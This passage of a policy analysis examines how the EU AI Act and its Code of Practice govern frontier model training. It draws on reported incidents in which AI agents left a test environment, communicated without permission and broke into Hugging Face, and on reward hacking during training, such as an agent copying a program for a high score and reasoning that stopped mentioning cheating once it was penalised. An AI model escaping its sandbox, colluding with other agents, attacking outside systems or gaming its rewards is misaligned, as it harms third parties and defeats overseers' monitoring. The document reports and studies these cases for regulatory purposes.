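Two sets of incidents have made it a practical question whether the duties apply before release. In July 2026, OpenAI agents left their test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators from METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and about 700 had joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The other incidents are the break-ins during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. The EU inquiry into them concerns access to three organisations.

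The OpenAI case is a good test of the narrow reading. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an "internal-only research model" drove most of the attack. OpenAI never intended to release that model, so The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* concludes that the duties in Article 55 may not apply to it.

This conclusion could be challenged on at least two grounds. OpenAI describes the internal model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part. If both came from the same pretraining run and GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market, then under the guidelines, the internal model would count as part of a released model's lifecycle. The AI Office could also rely on the duty to protect released models and their infrastructure, because the agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research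 systems. It would need to show that this access exposed a released model. OpenAI reports no effect on its products or customer data.

### Did staff let the training continue?

OpenAI began reinforcement learning for several internal research models in May and June. In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. According to OpenAI's technical report, all training for the model behind the attack ended on 25 July. Some training therefore continued after staff had seen warning signs, although the agent they saw may have been running a different model.

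It is harder to tell whether anyone considered stopping. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* criticizes the company's report for containing no reasoning from its employees. Wijk and colleagues could not fill this gap because earlier incidents from training were outside the scope of their investigation. The leaders who handled a later security incident, on 5 July, did not understand the significance of the agents' messages, which suggests poor communication as much as deliberate risk-taking.

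The decision OpenAI does describe was about an evaluation. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff traced it to agents using the message board. The staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

Continuing the training may have affected the model's goals. OpenAI later reviewed the records and found that cheating, attempts to probe the surrounding systems and unauthorised communication had all increased during training runs that contributed to the model. Some of this behaviour earned reward. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program without seeing the original found a way to copy it and received a high score.

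OpenAI says this reinforcement may have contributed to the model's behaviour in July. It attributes the unauthorised communication to a habit that began in training where agents were supposed to work together and spread to agents meant to work alone. Some training tasks also contributed because they depended on files that the agents had no permitted way to obtain.

On the narrow reading, no duty in Chapter V governed the choice to continue, because the model was a research prototype. On the wide reading, OpenAI had to assess and reduce the systemic risk during training, but could have chosen the remedy itself. Articles 10 and 17 would not have applied, because the prototype was not a high-risk system.

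OpenAI has since changed its own rules to require monitoring of written reasoning whenever it trains or evaluates models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol with tools. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to release and kept its largest planned run on hold, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). If OpenAI put these rules into its Framework, the AI Office could hold OpenAI to them as a signatory, though the same dispute about models that never reach the market would apply.

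### What the Commission has asked

The AI Office has sent requests for information to developers of advanced models, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin, citing Euronews, reports that both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient. The requests cover security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question is whether the companies run models in environments that the models cannot escape.

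*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission also wanted more detail about the breaches and to know whether they had affected organisations in the EU. Harm in the EU would strengthen the argument that a model's internal use affected people's rights there, but it would not remove the research exemption.

By 6 December 2026, the inquiries had not become formal proceedings. A spokesperson said the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. Stanciuc cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents might count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. To argue that, the Commission would have to defend something close to the wide reading. The companies could also point out that the attack on Hugging Face took place before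 the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August, although the duties already applied.

### Reporting a serious incident

Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of systemic-risk models to track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". In July 2025, the EU and China were the only jurisdictions with mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Commitment 9 of the Code sets deadlines for reporting to the AI Office, which run from when the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement in an incident.

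| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or theft of the model's parameters | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

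A signatory must report an incident even if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model was involved. It must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and submit a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The Commission has published a template for these reports and says that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

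On 20 July, OpenAI linked the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. If the Code applied, the first report was due by 25 July. A regulator could argue for an earlier deadline, because OpenAI had found on 5 July that agents had taken administrator control of one of its internal services. If that alone was a serious cybersecurity breach, the report was due by 10 July, the day before agents began extracting credentials from Hugging Face's systems.

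OpenAI informed the AI Office about the attack. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the attack was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents may not be. The Act's wording suggests two reasons why a similar attack might not have to be reported.

One factor is whether the model is on the market or is a new version of one that is. If GPT-5.6 Sol was on the EU market, its part in the attack gave OpenAI a reason to report regardless of the internal model. If the internal model had acted alone, OpenAI could have argued that it did not have to report. That argument would be much harder to make for a new version of a released model, because the duty already covers the released model.

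The other is the type of harm. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental-rights law. The definition does not list cyberattacks as such, although the Code does. A company that has not signed the Code could argue that an agent caused no serious harm if it only broke into a server and copied some files.

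The duty to report incidents also covers only serious ones. In the May sightings, agents had broken the rules, but if they had not yet caused serious harm, there was no serious incident to report. Under Commitment 9, a signatory's report on a serious incident must include patterns from its monitoring after release, such as near misses, that are probably connected to the incident. The signatory need not send a separate report each time a model in training behaves badly.

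When a report is due, it must contain a root cause analysis, in which the signatory describes the outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed or were circumvented. The Code does not mention rewards, training tasks or earlier checkpoints. The AI Office could still ask about them, because "including" leaves the list of factors open. But a company that followed the listed items literally could report what the agents did, what instructions they had and how they escaped, without mentioning that training had rewarded similar behaviour.

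## What can the AI Office learn about training, and what can it do?

The AI Office can demand any information it needs to check whether the provider of a general-purpose model obeys the Act, and the European Commission can take a model off the EU market. But unless the Office asks for more, developers only have to outline their training. No article expressly lets the Commission order a developer to change a reward or return to an earlier checkpoint.

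In the earlier example, a developer trains a systemic-risk model from January to June, catches it cheating on coding tasks in March and releases it in September. Suppose the developer repairs the faulty tests and continues the run.

### Technical documentation

Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested each model. The Future of Life Institute's *Annex XI* reproduces the minimum contents. A provider must describe its training methods, its key design choices with the reasons and assumptions behind them, and "what the model is designed to optimise for". It must also explain where its data came from, how it selected and cleaned it, and how much computation training took. On the four-level scale, these are duties to record and justify.

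Signatories of the Code can use the Model Documentation Form, which the European Commission publishes with the Transparency chapter. The recommended length is about 400 words for the training process and 200 for the reasons behind the main choices. The form's sample answer describes a model trained first to predict the next word and then on human preferences, to align it with human values. It leaves out who expressed those preferences and what they were asked to judge.

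The developer in the example could write that it used reinforcement learning on coding problems and that automated tests graded the solutions. This would be accurate, and the AI Office would learn what kind of grader the developer used. It would not learn that the tests had rewarded cheating in March, because fixing a broken test would hardly count as a key design choice.

The form calls for more detail on data. It recommends 300 words on how the developer obtained and selected its data, including how it had the data labelled and which models generated any synthetic data, and another 400 on measures to detect unsuitable sources. The examples given for those measures are illegal content and unlawfully processed personal data. They don't include text that could teach a model bad behaviour.

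These lengths are only recommendations. Annex XI requires information "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", so the AI Office could expect much more from a frontier developer. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, the Commission can also amend the annex to reflect technological developments, so it could require a list of graders and training environments without waiting for lawmakers to revise the Act.

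For models with systemic risk, Annex XI also requires a detailed description of "model adaptations, including alignment and fine-tuning", where applicable. Measure 10.1 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter covers this by requiring signatories to describe their safety mitigations in detail. But reinforcement learning meant to make a model better at coding is not a safety mitigation, even though OpenAI's model learned to cheat during such training. The annex is broader than the measure, so the AI Office could still ask for a description of this training.

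A signatory must have the information in the form ready when it places the model on the market, and must keep old versions for ten years after that date. The AI Office receives this information only on request. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) says each request will cover only the items strictly necessary for the Office's tasks.

### The public summary of training data

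Providers must also publish a summary of the content they used for training. The European Commission's *EU explanatory notice and template for the public summary of training content* confirms that this applies even to open-source models that are exempt from the technical documentation. The summary gives an overview of the data and lists the main collections, according to *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers*, a notice from Malta's data protection authority (IDPC).

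The summary could reveal that a developer used synthetic data. But it is an overview by source, so the developer need not explain whether the synthetic documents portrayed AI as well behaved or dangerous, which made a large difference in the experiments by Tice and colleagues. The summary also covers only content, so the developer need not describe the rewards used in training.

### The Model Report

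A signatory with a systemic-risk model must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it places the model on the market. It must do so without waiting for a request, and it may redact only what national security law requires. Commitment 7 of the Safety and Security chapter sets the contents, several of which concern training:

- **Development:** a high-level description of the training method and data, and how they differ from those of the company's other models.
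- **Specification:** the principles the model should follow, how it should prioritise them, which topics it should refuse and its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a conversation).
- **Safeguards:** what the developer did to make the model safer, and the limits of those measures.
- **Reasons for proceeding:** why the risks are acceptable, when that justification would stop holding, and how the company decided to go ahead with development and release.
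- **Plans:** the techniques the company intends to use over the next six months to develop the model further, and how future models may differ in capabilities and propensities.
- **Wider changes:** developments that affect how well safeguards work, such as a chain of thought that people find harder to read.

The chapter gives a good example of a limit on safeguards. Training on examples of undesirable behaviour can make such behaviour harder to spot later, as with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the blackmail test. A developer that reported this limit would warn the AI Office not to rely too much on a good score.

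The section on plans is the AI Office's best chance to learn about a training decision before it takes effect. If a developer intends to have its current model write training tasks for the next version, it must outline this in that section. The Office could then ask who will check the tasks. By contrast, the Office would receive the report on the example model in September, six months after the cheating.

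The duty to report wider changes might require a developer that penalised its model's reasoning to report the effect. The chapter gives only illegible reasoning as an example, whereas OpenAI's model kept writing readable reasoning that no longer mentioned the cheating. The duty should cover both, because either makes a monitor less effective. However, a developer can report only the changes it has noticed.

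The AI Office also receives some raw evidence. The developer must include all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If a model cheats in one run out of ten, five samples have a 41% chance of containing an example (1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 0.41). The Office can request more samples, and would need 29 in total for a 95% chance.

If the AI Office considers a company to be acting in good faith, the company may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late. Meanwhile, it must provide an interim report with its reasons for proceeding and any wider changes. The interim report need not include the description of training or the specification, so the Office might not have them until three weeks after release.

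The company must update the report if it has reason to believe its justification no longer holds, for instance because further training has materially changed the model's propensities. If it plans to release the changed version, it must finish the update first. Each updated report comes with a log of what changed and why. For its most capable models, the company must also provide an update at least every six months, with some exceptions.

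### Which training decisions the documents cover

Besides preparing the Model Report, signatories must keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessment and mitigation, and show them to the AI Office on request (Measure 10.1). They don't have to keep these records in one place. In the example, the decision to continue training in March would count as a key decision if the company treated the cheating as a safety problem. If its engineers treated the faulty tests as an ordinary bug, the company could argue that it had no key decision to record.

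The table shows what the AI Office could expect to learn about each of the six training decisions, assuming it has requested the documentation form but asked no further questions.

| Training decision | From the documentation form | From the Model Report |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Sources, selection and filtering, in a few hundred words each | The data in outline, and any filtering done for safety |
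| Specification and examples | Where the examples came from, in general terms | The specification itself, but the examples only in outline |
| Reward signal and graders | What the model is designed to optimise for | The training method in outline |
| Tasks and environments | Only what the developer considers a key choice or counts as data | Little, unless the developer changed them as a safeguard |
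| Rewarding or penalising reasoning | Only if the developer considers it a key choice | Any known effect on how well safeguards work |
| Continuing, rolling back or retraining | Probably nothing | How the company decided to proceed, if it treated this as a decision about risk |

The AI Office would learn most about the data and the specification, and least about day-to-day decisions in reinforcement learning. The drawback of this arrangement is that the developer decides what is important enough to report before the Office has seen anything. Defenders can point out that a frontier training run produces far more records than a regulator could read, and that reporting every broken test might make the important ones harder to find.

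### Requests for information

The AI Office can seek more than these documents. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can request "any additional information that is necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance". A request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required and set a deadline. The Commission can send one to any provider of a general-purpose model, including a provider that has not signed the Code.

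For the example model, the Office could ask for every alert from the training monitor between January and June, and for the staff's response to each. It could also ask which graders the developer used and whether any had rewarded cheating. Even if the duties start only at release, the Office might need these records to judge the developer's assessment in September.

The harder problem is knowing what to request. An official who has read only that automated tests graded the code has no particular reason to ask what happened in March. It would help if the Office asked every developer of a frontier model a general question about reward hacking during training, which it could do. Developers would have to answer accurately or risk a fine for misleading information.

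People who work with model providers can also alert the Office to possible violations through a new, secure whistleblower tool, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The Commission has opened a separate channel for companies that build on general-purpose models. Such a company might notice that a model cheats, but probably only the developer's staff would know that training had rewarded the cheating.

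### Evaluations with access to the model

Under *Article 92* of the AI Act, the AI Office can test a model itself after consulting the AI Board. It can do this to investigate systemic risk, or to assess compliance when the information it has gathered is not enough. It can appoint independent experts to do the testing and request access to the model, including source code.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out what this access may include. Evaluators can receive the model's parameters, use the infrastructure that hosts it and have at least as much access to it as the developer's own employees. They can inspect and modify the model's internal state while it runs, so they could, for example, try to suppress the signals associated with recognising a test. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging of the evaluators' activity. The regulation entered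 into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

This is better access than most outside evaluators get, but it covers the model rather than its training. The regulation lists the infrastructure for hosting a model and does not mention training data, reward functions or logs of the training run. "Source code" could include the software that trained the model, though a developer might argue that the term means only the software that runs the model.

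Earlier checkpoints would be especially useful. With copies from before and after the cheating in March, the evaluators could test whether it had changed the model's behaviour in other tasks. Under the Commission's guidelines, these checkpoints belong to one model's lifecycle, so there is a good argument that they are versions of the same model. However, neither Article 92 nor the regulation requires a developer to keep them.

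Finding suitable evaluators may also be difficult. The Commission must consider any contracts an expert has had with a model provider in at least the previous 12 months. People who have recently examined frontier models often did so under an agreement with the developer, as METR did with Anthropic. Such an agreement does not automatically disqualify them, but the developer can object to an expert's independence.

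### Could the Commission order a change in training?

*Article 93* of the AI Act sets out the Commission's powers to act on what it finds. The table also includes the fines in Article 101 and the urgent measures in the implementing regulation.

| Power | Main condition | Possible effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Request compliance with Articles 53 and 54 | It is necessary and appropriate | Better documentation |
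| Request mitigation measures | An evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk in the EU | Possibly retraining |
| Restrict, withdraw or recall the model | It is necessary and appropriate | None directly |
| Make a provider's commitments binding | The provider offers them during a structured dialogue | Whatever the provider has offered |
| Order interim measures | The matter is urgent, and there appears to be a breach | None directly, though the Commission could block a release |
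| Impose a fine | The provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently | Financial pressure to train differently |

The Commission can fine a provider that does not comply with a request under Article 93. Article 54, which requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative there, does not affect training. The first power in Article 93 does not mention Article 55, so the Commission cannot use it to make a developer assess its model's risks properly. It would have to fine the developer or first carry out an evaluation that raises serious concern, which means that on this wording it could more easily get a model withdrawn than require changes to make it safer.

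Whether the Commission can order a change in training depends mainly on the meaning of "mitigation measures". Article 93 does not list them. The Code's safety mitigations include fine-tuning and filtering training data, so the Commission could argue that retraining is also a mitigation measure. A developer could reply that the article concerns the risk and lets the company choose the method. If an output monitor makes the model safe enough, an order to retrain it would be neither necessary nor appropriate.

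The developer's argument is convincing where several remedies would work, but weaker where the evaluation has shown that only one would. If the Commission's experts found that the example model cheated in ways the developer's monitor missed, and that added instructions made no difference, retraining might be the only adequate measure left. Even then, the Commission would struggle to specify the reward, the data or the checkpoint, because it would need evidence that its choice worked better than the developer's.

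Binding commitments may be more practical. During the dialogue, the developer could offer to return to the checkpoint from before the cheating and to have someone outside the coding team approve new graders. The Commission could make both promises binding. It could then enforce a particular training decision without having to prove it was the right one. The developer would probably make such an offer only to avoid something worse, such as losing the EU market.

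Withdrawing a model from the EU market puts pressure on the developer but doesn't change the model's goals. The developer could still sell the model in other countries. It might also keep using the model internally to write training tasks for a successor, depending on how far the Act covers internal use.

### Fines and urgent measures

Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a fine can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* puts 3% at more than €9 billion for Alphabet. Article 101 sets the same limit for withholding information or access, although Lawfare gives a maximum of 1% for these failures. A company therefore can't count on a smaller fine if it hides its training records instead of revealing a breach.

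To fine a company, the Commission must show that the company broke a duty, for instance by failing to assess the risk from a harmful goal its model had learned. The fact that the model learned such a goal is not enough by itself. The Commission has five years from the end of the breach to impose a fine, and a request for information restarts that period. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

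In urgent cases, the implementing regulation allows the Commission to order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, without waiting for full proceedings. It can do this if the provider appears to have broken the Act and there is a risk of serious damage, for example to health. If the Commission learned in August that the developer in the example had ignored the cheating in its risk assessment, it could try to block the September release. The regulation does not mention pausing a training run, although its list of measures is open-ended.

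A company could go to court to challenge the Commission's power to order interim measures. Articles 92 and 101 authorise the Commission to set detailed arrangements for evaluations and fines, but they don't mention interim measures, and neither do Articles 91 and 93. The company could argue that the Commission has given itself a power that lawmakers did not grant. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model, and that its regulation only sets out how it can do so quickly.

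### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests were less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggests. The Office expected companies to have checked whether the rules applied to them, drafted their documentation, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply. Providers of systemic-risk models also received questions about Article 55.

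The subjects the Commission has named in public, such as security and external evaluation, do not include any training decisions. But the Commission gave these only as examples, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), so the Office may also have asked about rewards or environments.

On 11 September, a Commission spokesperson also mentioned its strongest power, saying that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Brando Benifei, who led work on the Act in the European Parliament, wants the Office to use its powers more actively. He complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

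The Office has limited staff for this work. Before its enforcement powers began, it had more than 140 employees, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Most had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Cybersecurity skills help in investigating break-ins, but judging whether a reward might teach a model to deceive people requires experience with training. The Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

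The AI Office can also draw on the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. The panel can send the Office a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk, as the European Commission's *Article 90* explains. It can also ask the Commission to request information from a developer to support the panel's work. One member, Hjalmar Wijk, co-wrote the independent investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

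On 9 October, the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of models, according to the European Commission. It also discussed self-improving AI and whether people can still monitor advanced models. Monitoring is the topic most closely connected to a training decision, namely whether to penalise a model's reasoning. The panel could ask the Commission to find out which developers do this. Neither the Act nor the Code explicitly requires developers to disclose it unprompted.

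On 16 November, the AI Office also presented a review of automated AI research to the Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). If models increasingly design the training of their successors, the six-month plans in Model Reports will become more important to the Office.

### What outsiders can verify

The public gets much less information than the AI Office. Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish summaries of their Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken a safeguard. The summary must describe the risk assessment results and the safeguards at a high level, but it need not describe training.

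Some developers already publish more than this. Google's safety and security report on Gemini 4 Argon gave figures for the run that accidentally penalised reasoning, and Anthropic's system cards include results on reward hacking and models' awareness of being tested. Companies can therefore discuss at least some training problems in public. But readers cannot tell which problems a company has left out, and they cannot repeat the measurements without the same models and training environments.

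In October 2026, METR carried out a rare check on such a document by reviewing the section of Anthropic's risk report on misalignment in high-stakes settings. The section concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk.

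METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, which led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public report could therefore have trusted the monitoring too much, even if every published statement was accurate. This is one reviewer's judgement of one company's report, and other companies' public reports may be more or less complete.

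The review also suggests that the AI Office should check in a Model Report whether the model is considered safe mainly because it can't do much harm. That reason may not apply to a more capable successor with the same goals. A signatory must state the conditions under which its justification would fail, so the Office can ask whether greater capability is one of them. The Office can also demand the withheld examples. METR saw them because Anthropic chose to share them, and the Code gives outside reviewers no general right to an unredacted Model Report.

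## Do management duties work, or should the law prescribe how models are trained?

A company can train a model badly even if nobody there intends harm. Suppose again that a monitor detects a model cheating on its coding tasks in March. The coding team's bonuses depend on benchmark scores, customers expect the model in September, and going back to an earlier checkpoint would waste a week of computing. Continuing would certainly benefit the company, while the harm is uncertain, would fall mostly on other people and might appear only in a later model. A manager who repairs the tests and continues training could therefore make the wrong choice without being reckless.

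A company's structure can cause the same problem. Engineers who see an alert may not know why it matters for safety, and the people who would understand it may never hear about it. OpenAI's handling of the warning signs before the Hugging Face attack suggests this kind of problem.

The EU mainly requires companies to organise themselves so that somebody is responsible for noticing and dealing with such problems. Lawmakers could instead decide which training practices to allow, or leave training unregulated and judge only the finished model.

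### Who is responsible under Commitment 8

Commitment 8 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter requires signatories to assign responsibility for systemic risk at every level of the organisation. They can choose their own structure, but those that adopt the one in Measure 8.1 are presumed to comply. The last column of the table applies the Measure 8.1 structure to the cheating model.

| Responsibility | Who has it | What they might do about the cheating |
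|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or another independent body | Ask why the company continued the run |
| Ownership | Executives in charge of the work that creates the risk, such as the head of research, and the managers below them | Decide whether to repair the tests or return to a checkpoint |
| Support and monitoring | Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or product development | Assess the risk and question the decision |
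| Assurance | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help where appropriate | Check whether alerts reach the right people and report to the board |

Making research leaders the risk owners matters most for training, because the person who can change a reward then also answers for the risk it creates. If only a safety team owned the risk, the head of research could treat it as someone else's responsibility. But research leaders also have the most to gain from continuing a run, which is a good reason to have a separate executive monitor them. Measure 8.1 does not give this executive a veto, so a chief risk officer who wanted to stop the run might only be able to take the matter to the board.

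Under Measure 8.2, people with these responsibilities must have appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. They need computing power to test whether the cheating has spread to other tasks, and the research team would rather use those processors for training.

Measure 8.3 requires signatories to promote a "healthy risk culture". Its examples include letting staff challenge decisions, giving risk assessors enough independence, and acting on internal reports. Another is not retaliating against anyone who gives the authorities information about a systemic risk that they reasonably believe to be true. Retaliation covers dismissal, demotion, lawsuits and bad evaluations. The Code gives less explicit protection to an engineer who only objects in a meeting. These practices are all examples, so a company that lacks one is not automatically in breach.

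At least once a year after release, a signatory must also assess whether it has followed its Framework. It must list any failures, explain them and plan how to prevent more. Through this review, the board can find out whether staff ignored a training alert, provided the Framework covered such alerts.

Article 17(1)(m), the corresponding rule for high-risk systems, requires an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of management and other staff. It does not require a separate executive to monitor those who run development, so one director at a small firm that sells a recruitment tool could choose the training reward, approve the test results and sign the file. But point (m) expressly covers design control and data management, while Commitment 8 concerns only systemic risk.

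### Evidence from other industries

In 2003, Coglianese and Lazer described this approach as *management-based regulation*. As Coglianese and Crum (2025) explain in *Leashes, not guardrails*, the law requires a company to write a plan for identifying and monitoring its risks, carry out protective procedures and document what it changes. Governments have used this approach for food safety, chemical plants and pollution, where sites differ too much for one detailed set of rules. Coglianese and Crum cite research that found fewer foodborne illnesses after the US government made food producers plan this way.

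*Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) provides the best evidence on pollution. In the 1990s, 14 US states adopted rules that made factories review their production processes and set their own goals and procedures for reducing toxic chemicals. Bennear followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants, some subject to these rules and some not. The plants under the rules reduced their toxic releases by more pounds and were more likely to cut pollution at its source. Because the study compares plants over time and across states, a national trend is unlikely to explain the difference, though the 14 states may have differed from the others in other ways that contributed to it. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* also found that such programmes can affect toxic releases, using differences in when states adopted them.

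Evidence on quality management itself is less encouraging. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) studied nearly 1,000 companies in California, matching those that had adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that had not. The adopters were far less likely to go out of business, and those that survived had faster growth in sales, jobs and pay. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not. The study did not measure whether the companies' products became safer. Well-run companies may also be more likely to choose to adopt ISO 9001.

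The closest parallel to Article 17's rule on design control is in US medical device regulation. The Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) original quality rules for devices, issued in 1978, covered manufacturing but not design. The agency later attributed about 44% of the quality problems behind voluntary recalls from October 1983 to September 1989 to design errors that adequate controls might have prevented. A separate study of recalls involving software attributed over 90% of software-related failures to design errors, usually a failure to validate the software before production. FDA's *Medical Devices; Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP) Final Rule; Quality System Regulation* (1996) cites these findings as reasons for adding design controls, which took effect in June 1997.

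These figures are good evidence of a problem, but they do not show that the new rule solved it. A later FDA presentation still lists design and software among the most common causes of recalls between 2003 and 2012. That does not prove the rule failed either, because devices became more complex and companies may have become better at finding faults.

The FDA also had to decide how early design controls should begin, a question that AI regulators now face. Manufacturers had objected that the controls would stifle creativity. The FDA exempted research and feasibility studies, and advised manufacturers to document where research ends and development begins. But it applied the controls to devices still in clinical trials, because controls introduced after the trials would come too late to be useful. An AI developer would find it harder to separate research from development, since a successful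 experimental run can turn into the next product.

Under these controls, FDA inspectors examine the manufacturer's procedures, but do not judge whether a design is safe or effective. If they suspect that a device already on sale is unsafe, they report it. An inspector with the same role at an AI company could ask who had approved a reward and how the company had checked it, but could not reject the reward on the grounds that another seemed better.

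### The breast implants that passed their audits

For years, the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved medical-grade kind. Up to 400,000 women worldwide received PIP implants, according to the European Commission's *Implementation of the Joint Plan for Immediate Actions* (2014). EU law had placed breast implants in its highest risk class since 2003, and an outside body audited PIP's quality system, but the fraud went unnoticed until 2010.

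The European Commission's two reasons are that nobody tested the implants in a laboratory and that the auditors always announced their visits. The auditors had the legal power to arrive unannounced. The French regulator eventually noticed from doctors' reports that an unusual number of implants were rupturing, and recalled them in March 2010. The medical consequences were less clear than the fraud, and an EU scientific committee concluded in 2014 that there was no convincing medical reason to remove intact implants.

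Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and later had them removed. PIP had become insolvent, and she sued its auditor, TÜV Rheinland, for €40,000. She argued that the auditor could have discovered the wrong silicone by looking at delivery notes and invoices. *PIP Breast Implants, the EU's New Approach for Goods and Market Surveillance* (2017) notes that national courts had disagreed about what auditors owed patients in such cases.

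The German court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the medical-devices directive required. *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) held that an auditor had no general duty to visit unannounced, examine devices or check business records, but had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations if there was evidence that a device might not comply. The Court of Justice accepted that the auditor's role was to protect patients, but left the conditions under which patients could claim compensation to national law.

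The ruling interpreted an old directive, and the EU has since made unannounced audits of medical-device manufacturers compulsory. But the ruling still shows how little a duty to audit a quality system may involve if lawmakers do not specify what the auditor must check. Annex VII of the AI Act provides for periodic audits and allows the auditor to run additional tests, but does not require unannounced visits.

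### What carries over to AI

The factories in Bennear's study could weigh the chemicals they released, so once they had to plan, they had a clear quantity to reduce. An AI developer has no comparable measure of how far a model's goals differ from the goals the developer intended, so it may reduce whatever its tests measure, as with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the blackmail test.

PIP knew what it was putting in its implants, but a developer may not know what its model has learned, as in the example of the cheating model. Better auditing would therefore help most against a company that hides a known problem, for instance by deleting alerts from a training monitor. An auditor who arrived unannounced could check the company's reports against a sample of the original logs, much as Schmitt wanted TÜV Rheinland to check PIP's declarations against invoices.

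No test can yet identify a model's goals with the certainty that a laboratory test could have identified the silicone. The ruling also relies on someone finding evidence that prompts a closer look. In the PIP case, that evidence came from ruptured implants, but a harmful tendency in a model might cause no visible failures before it does serious damage.

With 31,000 factories, researchers could compare those under a rule with those outside it. But only a few companies train frontier models, and their methods change within months, so regulators will probably never have statistics like Bennear's. They can, however, examine each company much more closely than a state government could examine thousands of factories.

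### Should the law prescribe or forbid training practices?

Supporters of direct rules can point out that a signatory of the Code largely chooses its own risk tiers, tests and remedies, so a company in a hurry can choose lenient ones. A rule that applied to every developer would reduce the competitive pressure to do so. It could also prevent a harmful goal from forming in a model, which is valuable if later tests might miss it. They can also cite the Code's recitals, which endorse the precautionary principle, especially where scientific data do not yet allow a complete assessment of a risk.

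The best candidate for a ban is probably penalising a model for mentioning misconduct in its written reasoning, which can hide cheating without stopping it. This ban would be easier to enforce than a general duty to train carefully, because an inspector could look for the penalty in the training code.

Even a ban on penalising a model's reasoning in training would be difficult to write. A penalty on the final answer, or a reward for clear explanations, might also change that reasoning. Google penalised its model's reasoning by accident, so a ban would have helped only if it had made staff check for such mistakes. Researchers would need an exemption to study the practice. Lawmakers could address these problems by banning only direct penalties, requiring developers to check for accidental ones and exempting models used solely in experiments.

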